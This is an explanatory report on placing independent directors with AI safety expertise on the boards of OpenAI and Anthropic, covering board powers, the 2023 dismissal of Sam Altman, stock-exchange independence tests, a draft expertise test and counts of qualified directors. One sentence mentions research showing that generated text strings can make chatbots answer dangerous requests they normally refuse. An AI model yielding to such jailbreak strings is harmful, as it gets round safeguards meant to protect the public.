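# Securing independent directors with safety expertise on the boards of frontier AI developers

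## What a board does at a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic are two of the best known. Each has a board of directors, a small group that holds final authority over the company and chooses its chief executive. At some frontier developers, the board can also delay the release of a new model. Few outside directors at frontier developers have worked on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from AI systems. Efforts to recruit more directors who have are recent and borrow heavily from older campaigns over who should sit on boards, such as those for women directors across Europe and for aviation experts at Boeing.

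### What directors decide and what they leave alone

Managers run the company. Directors meet several times a year, read papers that managers have prepared, ask questions and vote. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law-review study of AI start-ups, lists the usual business of a start-up's board as hiring and firing senior managers, approving the budget, pay and stock options, and advising on long-term choices such as a sale of the company. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) divides the work of boards in general into monitoring managers and supplying them with things they lack, such as advice, a good reputation and contacts among regulators.

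Releasing a product is normally management's decision. A board can get a say by reserving that decision, or a power to delay the release, for itself or one of its committees. Otherwise, it can put pressure on the chief executive because it can replace him, but the threat of dismissal is a blunt way to influence a launch date.

Appointment power is the legal right to elect or remove a given director. In an ordinary company, shareholders hold it, and venture investors in start-ups usually negotiate for board seats when they invest. The two best-known AI developers assign this power differently. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

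Boards delegate much of their detailed work to small committees of directors. An audit committee oversees the accounts, and a nomination committee looks for new directors. A safety committee, which may go by another name, oversees safety and security risk. The influence of such a committee depends on its powers and its members. When OpenAI (2024) first set up its Safety and Security Committee, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to evaluate the company's safeguards over 90 days. Its members included Sam Altman, who was responsible for those safeguards as chief executive, and five of the company's own technical and policy experts.

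An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and who, under a stated test, has no tie to the company that would bias their judgement. Chief executives cannot credibly grade their own performance, so independent directors are needed to judge their work, set their pay and, if necessary, dismiss them. Shapira and Nili consider the argument for independence won, since independent directors make up most of the board at almost all large companies and usually fill every seat on the most important committees. But they doubt that independence is enough. They borrow a list from management research of four things a useful director needs: independence, expertise (the ability to understand the issue), bandwidth (the time to attend to it) and the motivation to ask awkward questions.

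### Whom the directors serve

Suppose a model is ready, a rival is about to launch, and the safety team wants two more months of testing. How a director may vote on that request depends partly on the kind of organisation.

In an ordinary company, directors owe care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A director who favours the delay has to believe that it serves both in the long run, which is often easy to argue because disasters are expensive. Directors' duties also include a minimum of oversight. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, pension funds that held Boeing shares sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to monitor safety. A Delaware court let the suit proceed in 2021, and the defendants settled for $237 million, which Shapira and Nili report was far more than any earlier case of this kind had brought.

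A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI Group, which the OpenAI Foundation controls. A director of such a company can treat the public purpose as a reason for delay in its own right. But Delaware's statute doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each, and members of the public who stand to gain from the purpose cannot sue directors for giving it little weight.

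A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to a jury in May 2026, in Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He testified that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers rather than managing the organisation, and may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers had hired him at $1,500 an hour. His account of the general duties is conventional, but his view that OpenAI had breached good practice rested on facts that Musk's side still had to prove. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on those facts or the rest of the merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

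### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

The best-known test of a frontier developer's board came at OpenAI, before it had a public benefit corporation, when the nonprofit's board governed the whole organization directly. Three of the six board members worked at OpenAI. They were Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

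On 17 November, Sutskever and the three independents dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Brockman quit the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then offered both men a new laboratory and, according to the employees, jobs for anyone who followed them. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow. By 22 November, Altman was chief executive again.

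Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a board observer, who may attend meetings and see papers but cannot vote. Altman rejoined the board the following March, along with three new directors whom OpenAI described as experienced in leading global organisations and handling complex regulation. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the company, testified at the Musk trial that the replacements worried her because they lacked the safety experience of the directors who had left.

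Toner told the same jury that the board's quarrel with Altman had no single cause. She described a pattern in his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Altman rejected that description on the stand. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the new board and concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry, and over conduct that did not oblige them to remove anyone. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concern about product safety or the pace of development. *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (OODA Loop, 2024) noted that OpenAI released only a summary of the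 review. The two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, owed their seats to the outcome of the quarrel.

People have drawn opposite lessons from all this. OpenAI's employees told the directors in their letter that the board lacked the competence to oversee the company, and IMD, a business school, collected harsher verdicts from social media, including "hopelessly idealistic". On that view, a board needs experienced business people. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) stood by the dismissal and concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments must regulate. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee.

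If WilmerHale was right about the cause, the episode is poor evidence on whether safety-minded directors make better decisions about releases, but much better evidence about the limits of a board's power. Four directors had clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but within five days they gave in to pressure from staff and an investor, none of whom had a vote on the board.

### Why look for safety expertise

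The first reason is that directors depend on the people they oversee for most of what they know. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts" about what Altman, the chief executive, was telling them. One allegation at the trial, which the jury did not decide, was that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it needed none. In Schizer's opinion, no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

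A director who has run safety tests, or who knows how they go wrong, is harder to mislead. She can ask which dangerous abilities the testers looked for, how long they had, and whether anyone tested the version that customers will get. A well-meaning generalist may not know to ask these questions. Shapira and Nili, who interviewed directors and search consultants, add that an expert on the board can help it anticipate trouble instead of reacting to it. They also think giving an expert a permanent seat is better than hiring an adviser, because advisers leave when their contracts end and overconfident managers are the least likely to seek outside advice.

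The second reason is money. Delaying a launch loses revenue and displeases investors, while the harm that the delay might prevent is uncertain and may fall on people outside the company. Managers feel the financial pressure every day, so someone on the board should be able to describe the possible harm specifically enough for the board to weigh it.

Expertise does not guarantee that directors get the information they need, though. The OpenAI board of 2023 included the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its members still felt that they could not get straight answers. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. A safety-qualified director (one who meets a written standard of knowledge or experience in preventing severe harm from AI systems) would need both the knowledge to ask the right questions and a source inside the company.

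### The case against

One objection is that other people can do this work better. The company's own safety staff see the models every day and know far more about them than an outside director does. Outside auditors could inspect many developers and compare them. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* reported that Toner herself has called for such auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework". A regulator can bind all the competitors at once, so that being cautious doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

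All of that seems right, and it weakens the claim that a board seat is the most important fix, but it does not make the seat redundant. Safety staff work for the chief executive, and Campbell left OpenAI in 2024 after learning that the company would dissolve her team, which worked on the risks of very advanced AI. If no law compels a company to act on an auditor's report, the directors are the people who can overrule management, and it helps if they understand the report.

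Shapira and Nili warn that directors may defer to a colleague they regard as the expert and stop thinking for themselves, so adding a cybersecurity expert can weaken a board's discussion of cybersecurity. They cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud in 2001. Several of its directors were financially sophisticated, and one management scholar suspected that this had encouraged the others to leave financial questions to them. A specialist may also have little to say about the rest of the agenda, and a company can appoint one for show.

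Many directors share the concern that specialists are too narrow. *Well-Rounded Directors Favored Over Issue Expertise* (Morrison, 2024) summarises a survey of 502 directors by the search firm Spencer Stuart, whose report presents specialists as less able to contribute outside their field. Yet Spencer Stuart's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025) cites another of the firm's studies, in which only 43% of chief executives said their directors had the relevant subject expertise. Spencer Stuart is paid to find directors, and both studies recorded opinions about boards without measuring how the boards performed.

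Shapira and Nili, too, base their warnings on interviews and on general research into group decisions, and they are mostly writing about climate, diversity and cybersecurity directors. They place safety expertise closer to the traditional kind, which is knowledge of the company's own industry. That is surely the better comparison for a frontier AI developer, since severe risk comes from the product itself. The danger of deference remains, and is a reason to have more than one director with safety expertise.

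### Four ways to press for a seat

Outsiders who want different people on a board have four main instruments. Imagine parents who want a trained first-aider on every school trip.

- A voluntary target is a public goal for board composition with a date and no legal penalty, as when the school announces that every trip will have a first-aider by next summer.
- Comply-or-explain is a rule that a company must either meet a standard or publish its reasons for not meeting it, as when the school has to send a first-aider or write to the parents saying why it did not.
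- A quota is a composition requirement that a law sets and a sanction backs, as when the government fines any school that sends a trip out without one.
- A negotiated seat is a seat or qualification that a company accepts in an agreement with a regulator or in a court settlement, as when one school, sued after an accident, settles by promising a first-aider on all its future trips.

*Diversity in the Boardroom* (De Masi, 2025) recounts how European countries have used both quota laws and the softer recommendations of governance codes to diversify boards. Boeing's case ended in a settlement that included money. The company also agreed to appoint a new director with expertise in aircraft safety and to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight.

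## Defining an independent, safety-qualified director

Under Boeing's settlement, someone still has to decide which directors count as experienced. A retired airline finance chief, for example, may have spent a career in aviation without ever reading a maintenance record. The problem is worse in AI safety because nobody licenses its experts. With a useful definition, two strangers working from the same public documents would pick the same directors. Such a definition needs one test for ties to the company and another for safety knowledge.

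### The stock exchanges' tests for independence

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq both test a director's independence in two steps. First, the board must decide that the director has no relationship with the company that would interfere with the job, which NYSE calls having "no material relationship". Second, certain ties disqualify the director whatever the board decides.

Under NYSE rules, a director is not independent if, in the last three years, she has worked for the company or a close relative has been one of its executive officers. She is also not independent if she or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of that period, excluding board fees and pensions. Other rules cover executives who sit on each other's pay committees and recent ties to the company's auditor.

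The rule on customers and suppliers matters most for AI developers. Under NYSE rules, a director is not independent if she works for a company whose payments to or from the listed company exceeded the greater of $1 million and 2% of her employer's revenue in any of the last three years. Nasdaq's limit is the greater of $200,000 and 5% of the recipient's revenue, and it applies to people who run or control the other organisation.

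Suppose a bank with revenue of $20 billion pays $100 million a year to an AI developer with revenue of $10 billion. NYSE's limit is 2% of the bank's revenue, or $400 million, and Nasdaq's is 5% of the developer's revenue, or $500 million. The payments are below both limits, so the bank's chief executive passes both tests. Now suppose the developer pays $1.5 million a year to a small firm that tests its models for dangerous behaviour, and the firm's total revenue is $5 million. The limits are now $1 million at NYSE and $250,000 at Nasdaq, so the head of the testing firm fails both tests.

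That result makes sense given the exchanges' concern about directors whose livelihood depends on pleasing management, but it complicates recruiting safety experts, who often work for small organisations. NYSE treats nonprofits more leniently. It does not count donations as payments, and only requires the company to disclose large ones to a charity that an independent director helps to run. The head of a safety nonprofit that depended on a developer's grants could therefore pass the payments test, although the board would still have to consider whether the tie was material.

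These rules apply to listed companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic are private, though Anthropic (2026) has confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale, and OpenAI reportedly plans to list by 2027. If it lists, OpenAI Group would probably be a controlled company, meaning that one holder elects most of its directors. The NYSE does not require controlled companies to have a majority of independent directors, but it does require them to have an independent audit committee.

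### OpenAI's clause and two bank chiefs

OpenAI must also meet conditions that the Attorneys General of California and Delaware set in October 2025 in return for not opposing its conversion into a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under these restructuring agreements, most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) defines independent directors as people who are not employees or managers and who, "in the determination of the PBC Board", have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement.

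The clause sets no dollar limits or look-back period and does not require the board to publish its reasons, although "could compromise" sounds stricter than NYSE's "material". Outsiders cannot apply the clause because it depends on the board's opinion of its own members.

OpenAI soon appointed two directors who tested the clause. In July 2026, David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY, joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, pointed out that both men run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

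The profiles describe substantial business. According to OpenAI (2025), 20,000 BNY employees were building AI agents on an internal platform that uses OpenAI's models and others. The contract runs for several years, but American Banker's *BNY to give employees advanced version of OpenAI's ChatGPT* reported that the bank would not disclose its exact length or value. Nubank's assistant, built on an OpenAI model, handles more than two million customer chats a month, according to OpenAI. Nubank also helps distribute ChatGPT through a partnership, announced by Nubank (2025), that gives its customers in Brazil up to a year of free access to ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid plan.

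Both men would probably meet the exchanges' payment limits. BNY's revenue is roughly $20 billion a year, so it could pay OpenAI around $400 million before NYSE's rule disqualified Vince. Outsiders can't check how much it pays, because the price is secret. Under the restructuring agreements, OpenAI Group's board decides whether the men are independent.

The payment limits also don't cover a company's reliance on OpenAI's products, which matters more for safety. American Banker reported that BNY's contract includes early access to OpenAI's new models. If the safety committee wanted to hold back a model that BNY was waiting for, Vince would be overseeing OpenAI while the delay affected his own bank. Nubank has promised its customers a product that OpenAI has to keep supplying.

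The two bankers have reason to want careful releases, since banks suffer when software fails or leaks. BNY also has an internal board that reviews AI projects before they go into use. A ban on customers would exclude the heads of the many large companies that now buy AI. But the public cannot judge whether the ties are tolerable without knowing the terms.

Not For Private Gain classed OpenAI's promise of an independent majority as "potentially noncompliant". The campaigners conceded that Altman is the only director who works for the company, which satisfies a narrow reading of independence. But they argued that most of the other directors have business interests that could affect their judgement, and asked OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent and publish the standard it used. They are advocates, but the request is modest, since NYSE companies already have to disclose which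 directors are independent.

Whether a director counts as independent also affects committee seats, because the restructuring agreements reserve every place on OpenAI Group's audit and risk committee for independent directors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds Nubank CEO David Vélez and BNY Mellon CEO Robin Vince* (2026), a post from an e-commerce newsletter, reported that Vince was joining the audit committee. The OpenAI Foundation did not mention this when it announced the appointments, so the claim needs confirmation.

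### Shares and old jobs

The NYSE does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar to independence, because its concern is independence from management. A director with a lot of stock also has good reason to keep managers honest about the accounts. But shareholders bear the cost of delaying a model, so a director with $50 million in the company's shares could be entirely free of the chief executive's influence and still have a strong reason to vote for release. A director with shares in a rival could instead gain from a delay, and the exchanges' specific bars to independence do not cover those shares.

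Past employment is easier to test because it has dates. Vélez was a partner at Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that invests in AI companies, before he founded Nubank in 2013, so that job is far outside any three-year limit. But NYSE's rule on payments applies only to a director's current employer, so if Vince retired from BNY, the bank's contract would immediately stop counting against him. A researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024 would fail the employment test until late 2027, then pass it even if she still held OpenAI shares worth millions.

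A stricter clause for AI developers could keep the exchanges' limits on past employment and personal pay, and add the following:

- A director fails if she runs an organisation, or a department of one, that pays the developer or receives from it more than $1 million a year. Grants and donations count.
- A director fails if her organisation has privileged access to unreleased models or a deal to distribute the developer's products.
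- A director fails if she holds shares or options in the developer or a direct rival, apart from the standard grants for serving on the board, which the company must publish.
- If the company does not disclose a fact that the assessor needs, the director fails.

The first limit keeps NYSE's $1 million figure but drops the percentage, so it no longer rises with the size of the customer. A limit of $5 million might also be reasonable. Vélez and Vince would fail under the second point whatever the figure, assuming their companies' deals are still in force. The last point does much to help assessors agree, because it gives them no reason to guess what a secret contract contains.

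### What the audit committee rule teaches

The closest model for the expertise requirement is a US rule on financial experts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, and section 407 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to write the rule. The rule (SEC, 2003) requires a listed company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one "audit committee financial expert". If it does, the company must name the expert and disclose whether the person is independent of management. If it has none, it must explain why.

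Much then depends on who counts as an expert. The SEC's October 2002 draft focused on people who had done the work themselves, such as accountants, auditors and finance chiefs. Companies and their lawyers protested, and critics thought the standard so strict that very few people could be sure of meeting it (Mondaq, 2003). In January 2003, the SEC adopted a wider definition, which the law firm Perkins Coie welcomed as "more realistic" in *Financial Experts and Codes of Ethics* (2003).

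The final version still requires an expert to understand accounting principles, financial statements, internal controls and the job of an audit committee, but the expert no longer needs to have prepared or audited accounts. Experience of actively supervising someone who did so, or of assessing companies' accounts from outside, can be enough. The SEC cautioned that a reporting line alone is not active supervision, so a chief executive does not qualify simply because the finance chief reported to him. NYSE's looser rule requires one member of the audit committee to have accounting or related financial expertise, and lets the board interpret that requirement in its business judgement.

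In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (2005), the accounting researchers Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu examined whether the wider definition lost anything. They collected 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees and measured each company's abnormal return over the three days around the announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return expected from the market's movement. If a share rises by 3% when a 2% rise was expected, the abnormal return is 1%.

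Share prices rose, on average, when the new director had accounting experience, but showed no reaction when the director's financial expertise came from running a company. The gain was concentrated in companies that already had fairly strong governance, perhaps because an accountant can do more on a board that is prepared to listen.

This is decent evidence that investors saw a difference between having done technical work and having supervised it. It is weaker evidence that accountants made better directors, since a three-day price change reflects what investors expected. Price changes would also be a poor way to judge AI appointments, because investors might mark a share down if a new director seemed likely to delay products, which could be why the public would want her there. The distinction between doing and supervising still applies to AI, so a chief executive should not count as a safety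 expert just because a safety team once reported to him.

### A draft test for AI safety expertise

The draft below applies that lesson by requiring evidence that an assessor can look up. The minimum periods are judgements, set long enough to exclude a brief posting.

| Kind of experience | Evidence required | Not enough alone | Test it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research or evaluation | Two years of doing the work or directly leading the team, shown by named publications or a named post. The work must test AI systems for dangerous abilities, or develop ways to prevent misuse or loss of control | General machine-learning research, speeches, open letters, running a company that has a safety team | Strict and broad |
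| Safety management in a high-hazard or heavily regulated industry | Three years in a named post with direct responsibility for preventing death or serious injury, and authority to stop an operation or product | Finance, law or general management in such an industry, or a seat on a board | Broad |
| Security | Three years in a named post leading the defence of critical networks or facilities against capable attackers | Selling security products, or general military or government service | Broad, and also strict if two of the years went on securing AI systems or testing their capacity for attack |

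Both counts include only directors who pass the independence test. The strict count is limited to those with direct AI safety experience. The broad count also includes those whose experience comes from safety or security work elsewhere.

Before anyone relies on the table, two people should try it separately on the same set of biographies. Simple agreement will flatter it, because most directors obviously fail. Imagine 20 directors, of whom both assessors pass one and reject 16. They disagree about the other three, two of whom only the first assessor passes. They agree on 17 out of 20, or 85%. But the first assessor passed three people and the second passed two, and at those rates they would agree 78% of the time by chance. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

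(0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.32 is poor. The three disputed biographies would show which words in the table need revising.

### Four directors

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, passes the strict test for expertise because of his publications. He has worked for years on how to fool neural networks and how to protect them, and in 2023 he was one of the researchers who showed that strings of computer-generated text could make chatbots answer dangerous requests that they normally refuse. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) described him as the head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, but that post alone would not qualify him, because most machine learning has nothing to do with safety.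 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that is often critical of OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter "seems like a good choice".

Kolter's independence takes more checking. He co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI models, so an assessor would need to know whether OpenAI pays it and how much. He also attended OpenAI's launch party in 2015, which should not count against him and would not under either the exchanges' specific bars or the draft clause.

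Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, sits on the same committee. He easily meets the criterion in the security row because he commanded US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and carries out cyber operations. That experience is directly relevant to some of the committee's work, such as preventing the theft of model weights, the numerical values that determine how an AI system behaves. But his record doesn't include two years of work on the security of AI systems in particular, so he counts only in the broad version. If he could document such work, he would count in the narrower version too.

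Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis, is on Anthropic's board. He passes the broad test for expertise because he previously headed Novartis's drug development worldwide and was its chief medical officer. People in those posts are responsible for patients in clinical trials and can stop a trial that is hurting them, which meets the second row. Deciding whether to stop a trial also resembles a decision that AI boards face, where a promising product is expensive to delay and the evidence of harm is incomplete. His current job would not be enough on its own, because it is general management. As the chief of a large company that may buy AI, he would need the same check on payments as Vélez and Vince.

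Chris Liddell, who joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and a White House deputy chief of staff. He is also a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build fusion power plants. He meets neither version of the definition. Some of these companies could be considered high-hazard, but he managed finances at the carmaker and the paper company, and his role at the fusion company is a board seat. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it praised his experience in technology, public service and governance, and did not present him as a safety expert.

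### Too loose and too tight

Vince's case shows how easily someone could qualify under a loose definition. As a former chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, he would probably qualify under the US rules that require large banks to have a risk expert on the board. He would also pass the AI test if it accepted "experience in risk management". Yet a bank's risk officer mainly protects it from losing money, which takes different skills from working out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Most directors of large companies have managed some kind of risk, so a company could meet a safety target by rewriting its directors' biographies, without appointing anyone.

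A tight definition has the opposite problem because it excludes people who would do the job well. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, for example, co-wrote papers at Georgetown that explain technical safety problems to policymakers. She would fail the draft's first row, which requires work that tests systems or develops protections, and her policy work meets neither of the other rows. Many people would consider that result wrong. Adding a row for policy research would let her qualify, but it would also admit many think-tank fellows, and assessors would have to argue about whose reports were serious enough.

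Tightening the test can also make independence harder to secure, because a strict version favours people who have worked on the most advanced models, and much of that work happens inside a handful of companies. Former employees know where the problems are and may still have friends on the safety team who will talk to them, but they may also hold shares, feel loyal to old colleagues or hope to go back. A three-year wait reduces some of these conflicts, but AI changes quickly and their technical knowledge will be less current by the end of it. Hiring from a rival avoids the old loyalties, though the candidate may own the rival's shares. University researchers and government testers have fewer such ties, but there are not many of them. Recusal from particular votes can resolve only some of the conflicts.

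Which mistake is worse depends on what happens to a company that fails. The strict test can be severe if the only consequence is that an embarrassing number becomes public. If the company faces a fine, or cannot lawfully fill a seat, a test that almost nobody passes will produce bad appointments or pressure to weaken the rule, as the SEC's first draft did.

Publishing the strict and broad counts separately is better than combining them into one score. On expertise alone, one of the four directors above passes the strict test and three pass the broad one. A single score that gave Nakasone and Narasimhan half a point each would total two, as if together they were equivalent to a second director with Kolter's expertise. Whoever adopts the test should also set its dollar limits and minimum years before looking at any names, because they may be tempted to adjust a threshold when a director they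 admire falls just short.

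## Counting the qualified seats and finding who fills them

In November 2026, only two outside directors at OpenAI and Anthropic had the direct AI safety experience that the strict test requires. Both were on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and neither had a vote on the board of the company the foundation controls. Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November, had no such director.

A campaigner who wants to raise those numbers has to know who chooses the directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation's directors choose both their own successors and the company's directors. At Anthropic, a trust picks most of the board, and the company's founders dominate the vote for the other seats.

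The table counts every non-executive director as possibly independent, because fully checking independence would require details of payments and shareholdings that the companies have not published.

| | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the membership | September 2026 | September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Voting seats | 11 | 9 | 7, one of them vacant |
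| Possibly independent | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Strict count | 2 (Kolter, Christiano) | 0 | 0 |
| Broad count | 4 (also Nakasone, Desmond-Hellmann) | 2 (Nakasone, Desmond-Hellmann) | 1 (Narasimhan) |
| Safety committee | Safety and Security Committee, including Kolter (chair), Christiano and Nakasone | The Foundation's committee covers the company | Safety and risk committee: Narasimhan and Liddell |
| Appointment power | The Foundation's own board | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats, stockholders for three |

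Sue Desmond-Hellmann is in the broad count for the same reason as Vas Narasimhan. She is a physician who ran product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, so she was responsible for the safety of patients in clinical trials.

### Eleven directors at the OpenAI Foundation

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors. They were Sam Altman and seven people OpenAI described as independent: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The bank CEOs David Vélez and Robin Vince joined in July, and Paul Christiano joined after them.

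Christiano meets the strict test for expertise in several ways. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

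Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The Foundation's own announcement is more specific. It makes him a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, which is the arrangement Kolter already had. Since the Foundation appoints the company's directors, its version is the one to use. The sums are then:

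- OpenAI Foundation: 8 directors in June + Vélez and Vince + Christiano = 11
- OpenAI Group: 11 Foundation directors − 2 observers = 9 voting directors
- Strict count: 2 of 11 at the Foundation (18%) and 0 of 9 at OpenAI Group
- Broad count: 4 of 11 at the Foundation (36%) and 2 of 9 at OpenAI Group (22%)

OpenAI Group's count of zero matters less for decisions about releasing a model than it seems to, because the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the whole organisation, and both Kolter and Christiano sit on it. Even the critics at Not For Private Gain accept that the Foundation can halt a release. There is also a respectable argument for keeping the two men off the company's board, since directors who serve only the nonprofit never have to weigh its mission against shareholders' returns.

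But the company's board also makes decisions that affect how much money and time the safety staff get, such as approving the budget. Kolter and Christiano can attend the board's meetings but cannot vote.

Their votes at the Foundation only partly make up for this. According to OpenAI's page, the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. Not For Private Gain adds that the Foundation alone can hire them but shares the right to fire them. Nine of the 11 people who would vote on a replacement are also directors of the company, so Kolter and Christiano would need to win over four of those nine to reach a majority of six.

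OpenAI agreed with the Attorneys General to have two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, and it seems to have given both seats to its AI safety specialists. To have a voting director on the company's board who qualifies under the strict count, it would have to recruit a third specialist or swap one of these two with another director.

OpenAI Group also has fewer independent directors to spare than it seems. The restructuring agreements require a majority of the board to be independent, which means five of nine directors. Altman is an executive, so eight could qualify. The draft clause in the previous section would disqualify Vélez and Vince because of their companies' deals with OpenAI, leaving six. If two more were disqualified, the board would no longer have an independent majority.

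The same clause could reduce the strict count itself. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI models, and an assessor would need to know about any payments from OpenAI. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, well outside a three-year limit, but the announcement does not mention whether he kept any shares. Since missing facts count against a director, the harshest reading of the clause puts the Foundation's strict count at zero, which would misrepresent the two men's expertise. OpenAI could settle the matter by briefly disclosing the missing facts about each of them.

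Christiano also remains a senior adviser at the government centre, which evaluates frontier models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. This addresses the obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses some of its own expertise.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

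The new shareholders got very little say over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of stock:

- Class T is a single share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It elects and removes a majority of the directors, which means four of the seven. It carries no right to profits and no general vote on other matters.
- Class F is a single share held by Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.
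- Class A is the stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly Anthropic's business partners.
- Class E is for employees other than the co-founders. It has no economic rights and votes only on certain limited matters.

Suppose investors want to put an AI safety researcher in one of the three seats that the Trust does not control. If every holder of Class A stock votes for her and Founder LLC votes for someone else, she loses by 50.1% to 49.9%.

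Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to cast the Class F vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of the seven founders can therefore control that vote.

The founders' share of the votes is much larger than their share of the company. Each founder holds between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, or about 1.7 billion in total, including some stock options, according to figures Financial Express took from the amended prospectus. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, which implies roughly 13.3 billion shares. The founders therefore own about 13% of the company. Issuing more Class A stock would reduce that percentage, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes.

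Class F will disappear after most of the founders have gone. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, Anthropic's board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the board in any one year. Companies once used such boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

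The Trust's power is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted that the prospectus gives the Trust no right to dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. To remove him, the Trust would have to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them with people who would vote to do so. Removal would take four votes on a full board of seven.

### The vacancy on Anthropic's board

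In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given the Trust's choices a majority on its board. The Trust's other three choices were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent. Kreps resigned in May, and the board has not been full since.

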